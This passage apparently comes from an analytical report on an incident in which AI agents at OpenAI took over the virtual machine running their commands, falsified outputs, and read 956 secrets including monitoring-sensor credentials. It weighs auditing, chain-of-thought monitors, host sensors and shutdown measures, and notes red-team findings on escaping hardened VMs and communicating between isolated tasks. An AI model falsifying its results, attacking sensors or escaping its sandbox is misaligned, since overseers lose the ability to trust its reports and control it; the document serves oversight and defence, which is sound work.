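False outputs are a harder problem than the essay suggests, because the agents controlled the virtual machine that ran their commands. Remote attestation would not have revealed this, because the machine started with the right software and the agents took it over afterwards. A signing system on the host could record the command it sent into the virtual machine and the output it got back, but not whether the command ran.

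An outside auditor could keep a list of a company's runs. At the end of each day, the company would send the auditor one fingerprint for each transcript. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so the fingerprints for 50,000 transcripts would take up only 1.6 megabytes, and the auditor would learn nothing about the transcripts' contents. After an incident, the auditor could tell which transcripts the company had withheld or changed since that day. Somebody would still have to work out which runs were relevant, and tracing messages would help with that.

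Signatures and fingerprints would not have prompted anyone to look. On 27 June OpenAI had accurate information about the message board and let the test continue.

### OpenAI's monitoring since August

OpenAI describes the planned host sensors and the chain-of-thought monitor, which examines an agent's reasoning together with its tool calls, as separate sources of alerts. Their records could be checked against each other, but OpenAI's August plan does not include a routine comparison.

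The monitor alone could miss a falsified tool call that the agent's reasoning doesn't mention, so it would still be useful to match the tool calls with the sensor data in both directions.

The plan addresses delay. The monitors are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff might well have paused the test that set off the 27 June alert.

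OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any major training run of this kind. It also includes guidelines for investigating incidents. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to the company's *Safety* news page.

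OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses of models with tools. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has gone online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

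The automatic stop is a simple and useful check, and Anthropic's unsealed tests in the spring would have set it off immediately. But it would not detect an agent that falsified its results without leaving the test environment.

Politicians have concentrated on shutting models down. In August, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A faster shutdown would have limited the damage on 19 July, but only after somebody had noticed the problem. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions that test models and to support independent assessments. Independent assessors would need either records that the company did not select or a way to check the selection, as the investigators had in August.

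Agents may also attack the sensors. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company then had its strongest models attack its new defences. The findings include ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and to communicate between isolated tasks. An agent that escapes its virtual machine could reach a sensor on the host, along with any data stored there.
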